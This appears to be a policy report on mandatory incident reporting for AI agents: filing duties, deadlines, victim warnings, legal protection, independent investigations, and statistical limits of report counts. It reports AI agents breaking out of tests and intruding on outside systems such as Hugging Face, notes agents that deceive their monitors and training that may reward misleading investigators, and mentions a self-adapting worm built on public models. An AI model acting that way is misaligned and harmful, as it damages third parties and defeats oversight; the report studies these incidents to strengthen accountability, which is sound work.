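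Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who files and who receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. These choices depend on one another. For example, investigators can't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, so a system that includes investigations should usually record reporters' names and keep them confidential.

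### Four ways to assign the duty

A law can require reports from the developer alone. California and New York do this, and so does the EU for the most powerful general-purpose models, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Regulators have few such developers to supervise, and these developers keep good records. But a model's developer would not normally find out that the timber supplier went unpaid.

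The deployer is closer to the harm than the developer, but there are far more deployers, and many are small. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act gives reporting duties to both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which must tell the provider first.

Another option is to put the duty on whoever learns of the incident first, which might speed up reporting. However, two companies may each believe that the other knew earlier, and an affected party could break the law by failing to report its own loss.

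Finally, each party could report its own part of the incident to one body that merges the reports. US pesticide reporting works a little like this, but without the single body. Wei and Heim list farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies among those who report or share data. In US cybersecurity, where nobody coordinates the reporting requirements, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 of them, some of which duplicate each other.

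| Who must file | Hugging Face, which noticed the attack first | Open-weight agent on the building firm's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | No report until OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | No report, because the developer sees nothing |
| Deployer | The same, because OpenAI was running the agents itself | Possibly a report from whoever supplied the agent; none if the firm assembled it |
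| Whoever learns first | Hugging Face must report while it is still fighting the attack | The supplier must report, but may not know that an agent was involved |
| Each for its own part | Hugging Face reports an unknown agent, OpenAI reports later, and the body matches them | The firm, its bank and any software supplier each add what they know |

The legal duty to report should fall on companies that develop agents or supply them to others. Users and affected parties should have a right to report but face no penalty for staying silent. Tool providers could have a narrower duty to report what they suspect and answer the receiving body's questions, since a payment service, for example, can't be expected to investigate every transfer.

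The law should say that one company's report does not release the others from their duty to file, so that companies don't wait for one another. A company could meet that duty by confirming a report already on file and adding its own part.

### Agents that no developer is watching

Reporting is harder for open-weight models than the table suggests, because a developer that knows nothing about an incident has nothing to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo on the act in which New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, mentions modified models, but the memo refers to a developer's report on such a model, "if any".

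Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. They also object to using training compute to decide which models to regulate, which is New York's approach. An agent running on a small model can still empty a bank account, so they would instead consider the agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

This is a sound argument for including companies that package open-weight models into agents, but a weaker one for including people who build agents at home. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A criminal who released such a worm would not report it, whatever the law required, so the scheme would have to rely on reports from the worm's victims and from companies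 that saw unusual traffic.

Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. For a small firm that assembled its own agent, a short form and help recovering lost money are likely to encourage reporting more than a fine would.

### Deadlines and recipients

The table gives the main rules as of early December 2026. The dash means that Fischer and Presta do not name the recipient.

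| Rule | Who files | Recipient | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, deployer | National authorities | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the high-risk rules, now due on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
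| California, SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | – | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US federal guidance | Developers, voluntarily | NIST, NSA and CISA | None in law | October 2026 |

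New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, but victims can't sue under it (Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Members of the public can also file reports (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The state's new office may accept a federal law or guidance as an alternative reporting standard, which could spare companies from filing the same report twice (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*).

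No such federal standard is ready. In October, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents, according to Hoefer. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In mid-November, Michael was still working on the details with AI companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

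Congress may overtake this process. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would combine incident reporting with independent audits and override state law in three areas.

Who receives the reports affects what companies are willing to put in them. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies that cannot punish companies find it easier to win their trust. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make their own work look bad. The NIST centre that helped write the federal guidance has no power to punish, but its independence is in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Companies might hesitate to send candid reports to a body that seems close to politicians, and the public might wonder whether politicians would prefer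 to keep some reports quiet.

One solution is a single intake office, independent of both the companies and the White House, that passes each report to the regulators entitled to it. Companies would then file once, and no regulator could quietly discourage reports.

### When the clock starts

A 72-hour deadline can fall later than a 15-day one if the countdown starts later. According to Hochul's memo, New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred. Similarly, public companies in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. In both cases, a company can gain time by taking longer to decide.

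If a 72-hour clock had started with the security alert on 27 June, OpenAI would have had to file a notice by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the clock had started when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the notice would have been due on 23 July. If it had started only when OpenAI's lawyers decided that the attack met California's definition, OpenAI might never have had to file.

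Starting the clock at the first alert has a drawback, because most alerts turn out to be harmless. A reasonable compromise is to start it when anyone responsible for the agent has good grounds to suspect a reportable event, even if nobody knows the cause or the full extent of the harm. The on-call staff who saw the agents misusing an internal service on 27 June had such grounds, provided the scheme covered events inside the company. The law should also treat a contractor's knowledge as the company's, so that a developer can't delay a report by having an outside laboratory run its tests.

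An early deadline is only fair if the first notice is short and the company can correct it. Wei and Heim suggest this kind of staged filing for severe incidents, and the AI Act already allows an incomplete first report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice then expects updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. For agents, the stages could be:

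| When | What the company sends |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours if the harm is continuing, otherwise within 72 hours | The seven-question notice |
| Within two weeks | The technical supplement |
| Every four weeks until the incident is over | New facts, corrections and any newly discovered victims |
| Within 60 days of the end | Contributing factors and a plan to fix them |

Reporting on small incidents can stop after the first stage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests asking for more documentation when incidents are more severe.

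New York's form could delay the first notice. According to IRMI, it must include the reasons the incident qualifies for reporting, so a company has to reach a legal conclusion before it can file. It would be better to ask for those reasons in the supplement. The scheme should also let a company withdraw a notice that turns out to be a false alarm, but keep the notice on file so that a regulator can check the decision to withdraw it.

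### Telling the people affected

The deadlines in the table all apply to reports to governments, which do not guarantee that victims will find out. Merken and Scarcella note that every US state requires companies to tell people when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. But an agent can read private program files or submit false forms without exposing personal information.

Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists coordination with affected parties as a key practice, ahead of notifying the government. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. Because the guidance is voluntary, it gives victims no right to demand coordination.

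A scheme should therefore include a separate duty to warn anyone whose systems, money or data an agent has probably affected. The deadline could be 24 hours after the company identifies them. The warning should say what the agent did and when, which accounts and network addresses it used, whether it may still have access, and which records the victim should keep. OpenAI's email to Services Australia shows why the warning should also say explicitly if there was an intrusion, and reach a named person who confirms receiving it.

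The company that ran the agent should send the warning, because it can act soonest. When an outside laboratory is testing a developer's model, as in the Gemini case, the laboratory should send it. The developer should have to check that the warning went out, and send one itself if it didn't. Duplicate warnings are a nuisance, but a victim who gets none may leave the security hole unfixed for weeks.

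When neither company can tell whom the agent affected, the receiving body should look for a match among its reports or, if the agent may have reached many people, publish a notice that helps them check. Police may occasionally ask to delay a warning to avoid alerting a suspect. That reason rarely applies when the agent belongs to the company giving the warning, and a company's wish to finish its own investigation should never justify a delay.

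### The case for legal protection

A candid report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. The central difficulty, according to Hoefer, is that this information can help other companies prevent future incidents but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor win a case about the reported one.

Aviation protects people who report safety incidents. In the United States, pilots and other staff can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed over to NASA because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use the reports for enforcement. A pilot who reports promptly can also avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation. These protections don't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

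EU Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation staff to report listed events within 72 hours and limits punishment for honest mistakes that come to light only because of the report. It does not protect wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

Under a 2005 federal law, US hospitals can send their analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't then order the hospitals to hand them over. The patient's medical record remains available, so an injured patient can still find out which drug a nurse gave, though perhaps not what the hospital later concluded about it.

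GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reporting. A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if the company meets set conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes combining this protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

According to an unnamed official, a White House task force urged agencies in November to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months, because the old thresholds for taking action might discourage companies from sharing information (金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026)). The task force gave this advice at a private meeting, so a company that then reported an incident could not have relied on it in court.

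### Whether protection brings in more reports

There is less evidence that legal protection works than its popularity suggests. ASRS has received more than two million reports since the 1970s, and Wei and Heim attribute this success partly to its protections. But the Federal Aviation Administration also involved interested groups early in the design to win the industry's support, and nobody can observe how many reports ASRS would have received without the protections.

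In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. This shows that doctors worry about lawsuits, but even with that protection they might not report more, because they would still be short of time.

The US railway regulator modelled its reporting system on ASRS and also had NASA run it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Similar protection and the same trusted recipient were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. AI companies may be more like railways than airlines here. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete fiercely, guard technical information and have almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

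Protecting individuals may be easier to justify than protecting companies. The aviation programmes mostly protect people who could lose their licence or job. An engineer who reports that a monitor was switched off needs the same protection, and victims lose nothing if the engineer has it. California's law protects employees who raise concerns, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this as a difference from New York's law.

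### What protection could cost

Victims may lose the evidence they need if a deployer can make its records secret by attaching them to a report. The timber supplier has no log of what the agent did, so without the deployer's records it might never prove its case. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have similarly used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public.

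Protection could also weaken deterrence. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The prospect of official attention may have made companies more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by a further 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. These results concern stolen data rather than agents, but they are better evidence than a survey of intentions.

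Third, keeping every report secret weakens public accountability, because voters can't tell whether a regulator is ignoring a dangerous pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for a developer's other obligations, with no blanket safe harbour.

Fischer and Presta observe that developers are mostly not liable when their agents break out and hack somebody, partly because the main US computer crime law requires intentional access. A broad safe harbour would therefore remove one of the few remaining sources of pressure on them. But Wei and Heim warn that companies sometimes keep fewer records when they fear lawsuits, which leaves victims and investigators worse off.

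The hospital law suggests that a scheme can protect what a company writes in its report without protecting the facts. A court could not use the deployer's statement that "we should have checked new account numbers" as an admission, but the supplier could still obtain the trace, the payment record and the approval screen. Sending a copy of a trace to the receiving body should not make the original secret. To stop companies from keeping no trace, the law should set out what they must record, as GovAI also recommends.

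Legal protection should depend on whether the company had to report. A voluntary report of a near miss deserves the most protection, since there are no victims to compensate and the scheme would otherwise receive no report. If a company is already required to report a serious incident, a lower fine for early and complete reporting is more appropriate than immunity. Neither form of protection should stop a victim from seeking compensation.

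Some acts should never qualify for protection:

- filing a false report or leaving out known facts
- deleting or altering evidence
- failing to warn people the agent has affected
- letting an agent continue after learning that it is causing serious harm
- deliberately using an agent to break the law
- repeating a failure that the company had said it fixed

A government could run a one-year pilot that protects reports of near misses and leaves other reports as they were, then compare changes in the number and detail of each. It should publish the results. If only near-miss reports increased, that would be encouraging, but the protection would not have achieved much if those reports contained only trivial events.

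### Who investigates, and with what powers

Companies can investigate most incidents themselves, but some should automatically go to an independent body. These include incidents in which an agent causes death or serious injury, gains access to an outsider's systems, or deceives its monitors. The body should also be able to step in when companies give conflicting accounts or when a failure returns after a supposed fix.

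METR's six days at OpenAI were useful partly because OpenAI cooperated, but OpenAI also set the limits of the work. An independent body needs the power to choose its own questions, interview staff and contractors, re-run the task on the same model, and order companies to preserve and hand over records. It needs these powers over deployers and tool providers as well as developers, because a payment service may hold the decisive record. Re-running the task matters because, as Matias and Zhang warn, training can reward models for misleading investigators.

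The body should publish its findings without asking the company's permission. A company could ask the body to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but the body should decide whether to do so and state what kind of information it left out.

The investigating body does not need the power to fine anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without regulating the companies involved, and lets them take part. Wei and Heim think this encourages cooperation, partly because participants gain access to information. A separate regulator can impose penalties after gathering its own evidence. Companies with the most expertise could steer the investigation, so the affected party should also have the right to take part.

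GovAI's policy brief by Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations. The table pairs each with a 2026 case that shows why it might help.

| GovAI's recommendation | A relevant case |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | OpenAI's early alerts stayed inside the company |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The agent in the Medicare portal ran on a model still in training |
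| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | METR could not examine OpenAI's safeguards |
| Make agents easier to trace to their operators | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic found a visa application from May in late September |
| Pilot safe harbours | OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia, though it gave its unfinished investigation as the reason |
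| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed its tests two days after the 5 July alert, and the agents then reached the internet |

The last recommendation is easy to neglect because the public has usually stopped paying attention by the time a fix is due. The federal guidance advises developers to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent. After a serious incident, someone outside the team that runs the agent should have to approve the restart.

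Each fix should have a named owner, a deadline and a test. In the invoice case, the accounting-software company could promise that its agent will flag new account numbers by 1 March, and then show that the agent flagged them in 100 replays with forged invoices. If the company rejects a recommendation, it should publish its reasons. The receiving body should check again six months later, since an update may have undone the fix.

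### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of what the EU's rules can do after an incident. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more detail about their agents' break-ins and whether these had affected organisations in the EU. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January.

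A European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point, it had no formal case open and had not found that either company broke the law. Some reports, including Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), nevertheless say that the EU is already investigating.

If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Lawyers already dispute the Act's reach, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research, since both sets of break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

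A new law could avoid this argument by stating that the research exemption ends when an agent affects anyone outside the test. It should also separate enforcement from the urgent work of finding out what happened. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still reading the companies' answers. That pace may be normal for a case that could end in a large fine, but other developers ran similar tests throughout those months. GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

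## What counts of reports can and cannot show

The number of reports can rise because agents do more harm, because people use them more, or because more people report the harm they see. A rise therefore doesn't by itself show that agents are becoming more dangerous.

### Why a count rises

Suppose customers report 30 wrong payments by the accounting agent one year and 60 the next. If the agent made one million payments in the first year and three million in the second, the reported rate fell from 30 per million to 20. The true rate may still have risen if customers grew tired of filling in forms.

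Willingness to report can change within weeks. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of an antidepressant. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects that followed. The national monitoring centre received about 6 a month before any media coverage and about 79 a month in late 2018, while television news was running stories about the switch. Some patients may have felt worse because they expected to. A news story about misdirected payments can't cause more of them in this way, but it would prompt many bookkeepers to check their accounts, and some would find errors from months earlier.

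The number of reports can also keep growing for years as a scheme becomes established. Howell, Burns and colleagues report in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015) that England's acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. They attribute the growth to government pressure and the willingness of staff to report, not to worsening care.

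### What to divide by

To turn a count of reports into a rate, a scheme must divide it by a measure of how much people used the agents, such as tasks, tool calls or hours of operation. The choice of measure can change which of two rates is higher, as in the invented figures below.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks run | 2 million | 1 million |
| Tool calls per task | 5 | 50 |
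| Reports per million tasks | 20 | 40 |
| Reports per million tool calls | 4 | 0.8 |

Agent B's rate is twice as high per task but one-fifth as high per tool call. The rate per task is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over a job, while the rate per tool call is more useful to an engineer comparing how reliably the agents carry out single actions. For a particular harm, the best denominator is usually the number of opportunities to cause it, such as payments made or delete commands run. Hours of operation are a suitable denominator for an agent that runs continuously, such as one that monitors an inbox, although a faster model will do more in each hour.

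Deployers have most of these figures, and tool providers could check them against the calls they received. Companies should report the totals every quarter, separating testing from public use, because most known cases from 2026 happened during training or tests. Nobody will have a reliable total for open-weight agents that people run on their own computers.

Crash counts for automated vehicles in the US are hard to compare because they lack denominators. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company that reports more crashes may just have more cars on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has urged NHTSA to require mileage in a standard form. In June 2025, a new threshold for property damage also excluded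 some minor crashes from reporting, so a fall in the count after that date may reflect the rule change rather than safer driving.

### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

A public catalogue of agent failures shows how much a total can depend on how events come to light. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Somebody suffered actual harm in 184 of them (38%).

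That figure does not mean that 38% of agent failures cause harm. The share depends almost entirely on how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Researchers usually disclose a flaw before anyone gets hurt, while an agent's harmless mistake seldom makes the news. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations next year, the share of reports involving harm would fall from 38% to 27% without anyone being safer. A single prolific source can also lower the share. Kumar and colleagues also looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of those involved harm. Without the 75 records from one security research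 website, the figure is 31%.

The registry's figures on autonomy are even easier to misread. Among those 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. The table separates the records by how they became public.

| Autonomy during the event | Harm in all records | Harm in attacks and failures | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
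|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most of the gap disappears. At every level of autonomy, at least three-quarters of the attacks and failures involved harm, but attacks and failures make up more than half of the records on fully autonomous systems and only a twelfth of those on assistants. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, and got 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

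This does not show that autonomy is safe, either. If autonomous agents do fail more often, the extra failures would appear in the registry as a larger share of attacks and failures, and adjusting for the disclosure route would remove part of the effect researchers wanted to measure. Settling the question would require data on how many tasks each kind of agent ran and how many went wrong.

The registry is better suited to finding gaps in safety tests, because one well-documented failure is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, so a developer that relied only on InjecAgent would never test for the 92 failures in the registry that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could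 have affected what they looked for, but anyone can check the sources behind each record.

### Looking for an unusual share of reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a medicine, so they check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it, compared with reports about other products. This method is called disproportionality analysis.

Suppose a scheme has 200 reports that name a particular payment tool, and 20 of them concern unauthorised payments. Among the 5,000 reports about everything else, 50 concern unauthorised payments. The proportional reporting ratio is:

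(20 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 5,000) = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes one common rule, which flags a combination if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test suggesting that chance is an unlikely explanation. This tool would easily meet those criteria.

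Now suppose a newspaper writes about the tool, and reports of its unauthorised payments triple to 60 while all other reports stay the same. The tool now has 240 reports, a quarter of them about unauthorised payments, and the ratio jumps to 25 even though the tool is no more dangerous than before. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest following the ratio over time, which here would show that it had already reached 10 before the article. They add that recent studies have found that publicity affects signal detection less than people once thought.

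A low ratio does not prove that a tool is safe. If the tool also had a faulty login page that produced 2,000 complaints, unauthorised payments would be 20 of 2,200 reports and the ratio would drop to 0.9. The people running the scheme would then see nothing unusual in the ratio, even though the tool was still making unauthorised payments.

The ratio also depends on which tools are in the comparison group. A calendar tool cannot make an unauthorised payment, so any payment tool will look bad beside it. If 40 of the 50 other payment reports came from 500 reports about rival payment tools, the ratio against those rivals would be only 1.25. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) tested a narrower comparison like this on four drugs. Comparing each drug only with others for similar diseases removed up to 63% of the false signals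 that came from the disease itself. But comparing drugs only within the same chemical class missed many known side effects, including all of those for the diabetes drug metformin. Similarly, comparing payment tools only with each other would hide a flaw they all shared.

### How often such signals are right

Grundmark and colleagues say that most of the raw signals in the EU's drug safety database are noise, but that the method can find real dangers years earlier than manual review.

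*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 safety signals, or possible risks, that the US drug regulator identified from its reports between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the regulator had resolved 413 of them, and it took action on 78% of those, nearly always by changing the drug's label. Published research was available on 57 of the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and it supported the regulator's action in only 17. The other 40 were not necessarily false alarms, because the regulator may have had unpublished evidence. But a label change shows only that officials took a signal seriously, not that the drug caused the harm.

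Signals that academics publish have fared worse. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, found 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs and looked for later studies that had tested them. No study had confirmed any of the 56, and nearly all had never been tested, although other papers had cited the original studies a median of seven times.

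The size of the ratio is also a poor guide to the size of the risk, so a tool with a ratio of 10 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a ratio of 5. Loke and colleagues describe one comparison of 125 side effects in which the ratios matched the results of systematic reviews only weakly. Another comparison found closer agreement, but it used 15 reactions that regulators had already accepted as real.

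A scheme for agents should calculate these ratios every week or so and treat a high one as a reason to read the reports. A reader might find that 15 of the 20 unauthorised payments came from one firm on one afternoon. The scheme can also look for the same pattern in a separate source, such as banks' dispute records. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends this kind of replication for drugs, because a ratio reflects people's reporting habits as well as the product. Investigators still need the traces to work out whether the tool caused the payments.

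### Estimating what nobody reported

A reporting scheme with two lists of incidents can estimate the total number of incidents using a method similar to capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the scheme receives reports of 60 wrong payments by one product, banks' dispute records contain 50, and 15 payments appear in both. The scheme therefore caught 15 of the banks' 50, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all wrong payments, its 60 reports imply a total of 200:

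60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

The two lists together contain 95 different payments (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 are on neither. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 130 to 260.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a payment neither more nor less likely to be on the other. The table shows how wrong the estimate can be when the true total is 200 and the lists still contain 60 and 50 payments.

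| Situation | Matches found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 15 | 200 |
| Banks tell customers to report to the scheme | 30 | 100 |
| People who complain to their bank don't bother with the scheme | 5 | 600 |
| The lists are independent, but a third of the matches go unnoticed | 10 | 300 |

Referrals are a particular problem because they make a scheme look more complete than it is. In the second row, the scheme would seem to catch 60% of wrong payments when it catches 30%. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a Belgian study of how completely doctors reported cases to the authorities, acknowledges this problem, because the microbiologists who supplied its second list also had a legal duty to report cases. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, warn that direct referrals between sources can seriously bias even the more elaborate statistical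 models. A bank is right to refer customers to the scheme, but it should mark those cases so that analysts can account for them.

A similar error arises when some losses are easier to notice than others. A lost payment of €40,000 will probably reach both lists, and one of €40 may reach neither, so the estimate will be too low. Analysts can reduce this bias by estimating large and small payments separately. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* did this with police and hospital records, grouping deaths by factors such as the victim's sex and the number of vehicles involved. The rules for deciding when two records described the same death affected the result much more than the grouping did. For agent incidents, including the same task identifier or payment reference in both lists would make matching records far more reliable.

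Two lists alone are not enough to test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three. The accounting-software company's support tickets could be the third list, although support staff may also refer customers to the bank.

### Auditing a sample of traces

A more direct way to check completeness is to pick tasks at random, read their traces, and see whether the company reported the events it should have. Howell and colleagues cite a similar 2007 check in hospitals, which reviewed patients' case notes and found that England's reporting system had identified only 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

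Suppose an auditor reads 2,000 traces from a company's million tasks and finds eight reportable events, two of which the company had reported. That suggests the company reports 25% of such events, but with only eight cases the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Because reportable events are rare, a purely random sample has to be very large to narrow that range.

The auditor can learn more from the same effort by reading a larger share of the suspicious tasks than of the ordinary ones. Suppose 10,000 of the million tasks ended in a refund, a restored backup or some other sign of trouble. The auditor reads 1,000 of these and finds 50 reportable events, then reads 1,000 of the remaining 990,000 and finds one. At those rates, there would be about 500 events among the suspicious tasks and about 990 among the rest. The second estimate is based on a single event, so the auditor should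 read more ordinary tasks before publishing a total.

The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company could otherwise hand over only its best-looking records. Two people should judge each doubtful trace independently. Many companies could start cheaply by extending the automated checks of stored logs that Sidhu and colleagues describe. But a trace audit can't replace a survey of payees, because some wrong payments look normal in the trace.

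### Why counts should not rank developers

Ranking AI companies by their number of incidents would be similar to what English regulators did when they used the rate of reported incidents to help assess how safe each hospital was. Howell and colleagues tested whether it made sense to use the rate this way.

They calculated reports per 100 admissions for each hospital trust in 2011. Even with this denominator, the reporting rate had no significant relationship with patients' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, or with patients' opinions of their care. However, trusts reported more if staff said that the trust encouraged reporting and told them what had changed as a result, and less if staff said it punished the people involved. These correlations were weak and left most of the variation between hospitals unexplained.

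Death rates are a crude measure of safety, and a better one might have revealed some connection between safety and reporting rates. Hospitals with more doctors per bed did report fewer harmful events. Their patients may have been safer, but doctors also file fewer reports than other staff. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI developers, because nobody publishes comparable data on use. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching old test records. A developer that never searched would have found none, and a ranking by count would rate it the safest. NHTSA similarly warns that a car manufacturer whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Rankings would also give companies a reason to search less, so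 the scheme would lose the reports it most needs.

A scheme can still publish each company's incidents, provided it also publishes how much people used the company's agents, how the company looked for problems, and whether the company or an outsider found each one. If a large developer reports nothing all year, the receiving body should ask how the developer looked for problems. Governments that want to compare developers should have the same auditors sample each developer's traces in the same way. Even then, one overall score would mean little, because coding agents and shopping agents do such different work.

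### Measures that test the scheme itself

The number of reports is also a poor measure of whether the scheme works. These four measures are better.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Median days from the event to the first alert, and from the alert to someone understanding it | Slow discoveries are missing from recent figures |
| Completeness | Share of reportable events in audited traces that the company had reported | Some harm looks normal in a trace |
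| Repeat incidents | Incidents involving a flaw after the company said it had fixed it, per million tasks | A company can describe the repeat as a new flaw |
| Fixes verified | Share of promised fixes that somebody outside the responsible team has tested, and share that passed | Companies may do the easy ones first |

Time to detection needs the most care to interpret. In early December 2026, every known incident from November had a detection time of less than six weeks, because less than six weeks had passed since it happened. The scheme should therefore wait a year before comparing one quarter's incidents with another's. A thorough search of old records also raises a company's average detection time, as happened when Anthropic found a visa application from four months earlier. The figures should list incidents found through such searches separately, so that companies aren't penalized for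 searching.

The receiving body can also test detection without waiting for harm to occur. If the company agrees, the body could have an agent contact a decoy server or use a fake password, then time how long the company takes to notice. The test's exact start time is known, which is rarely true of a real incident.

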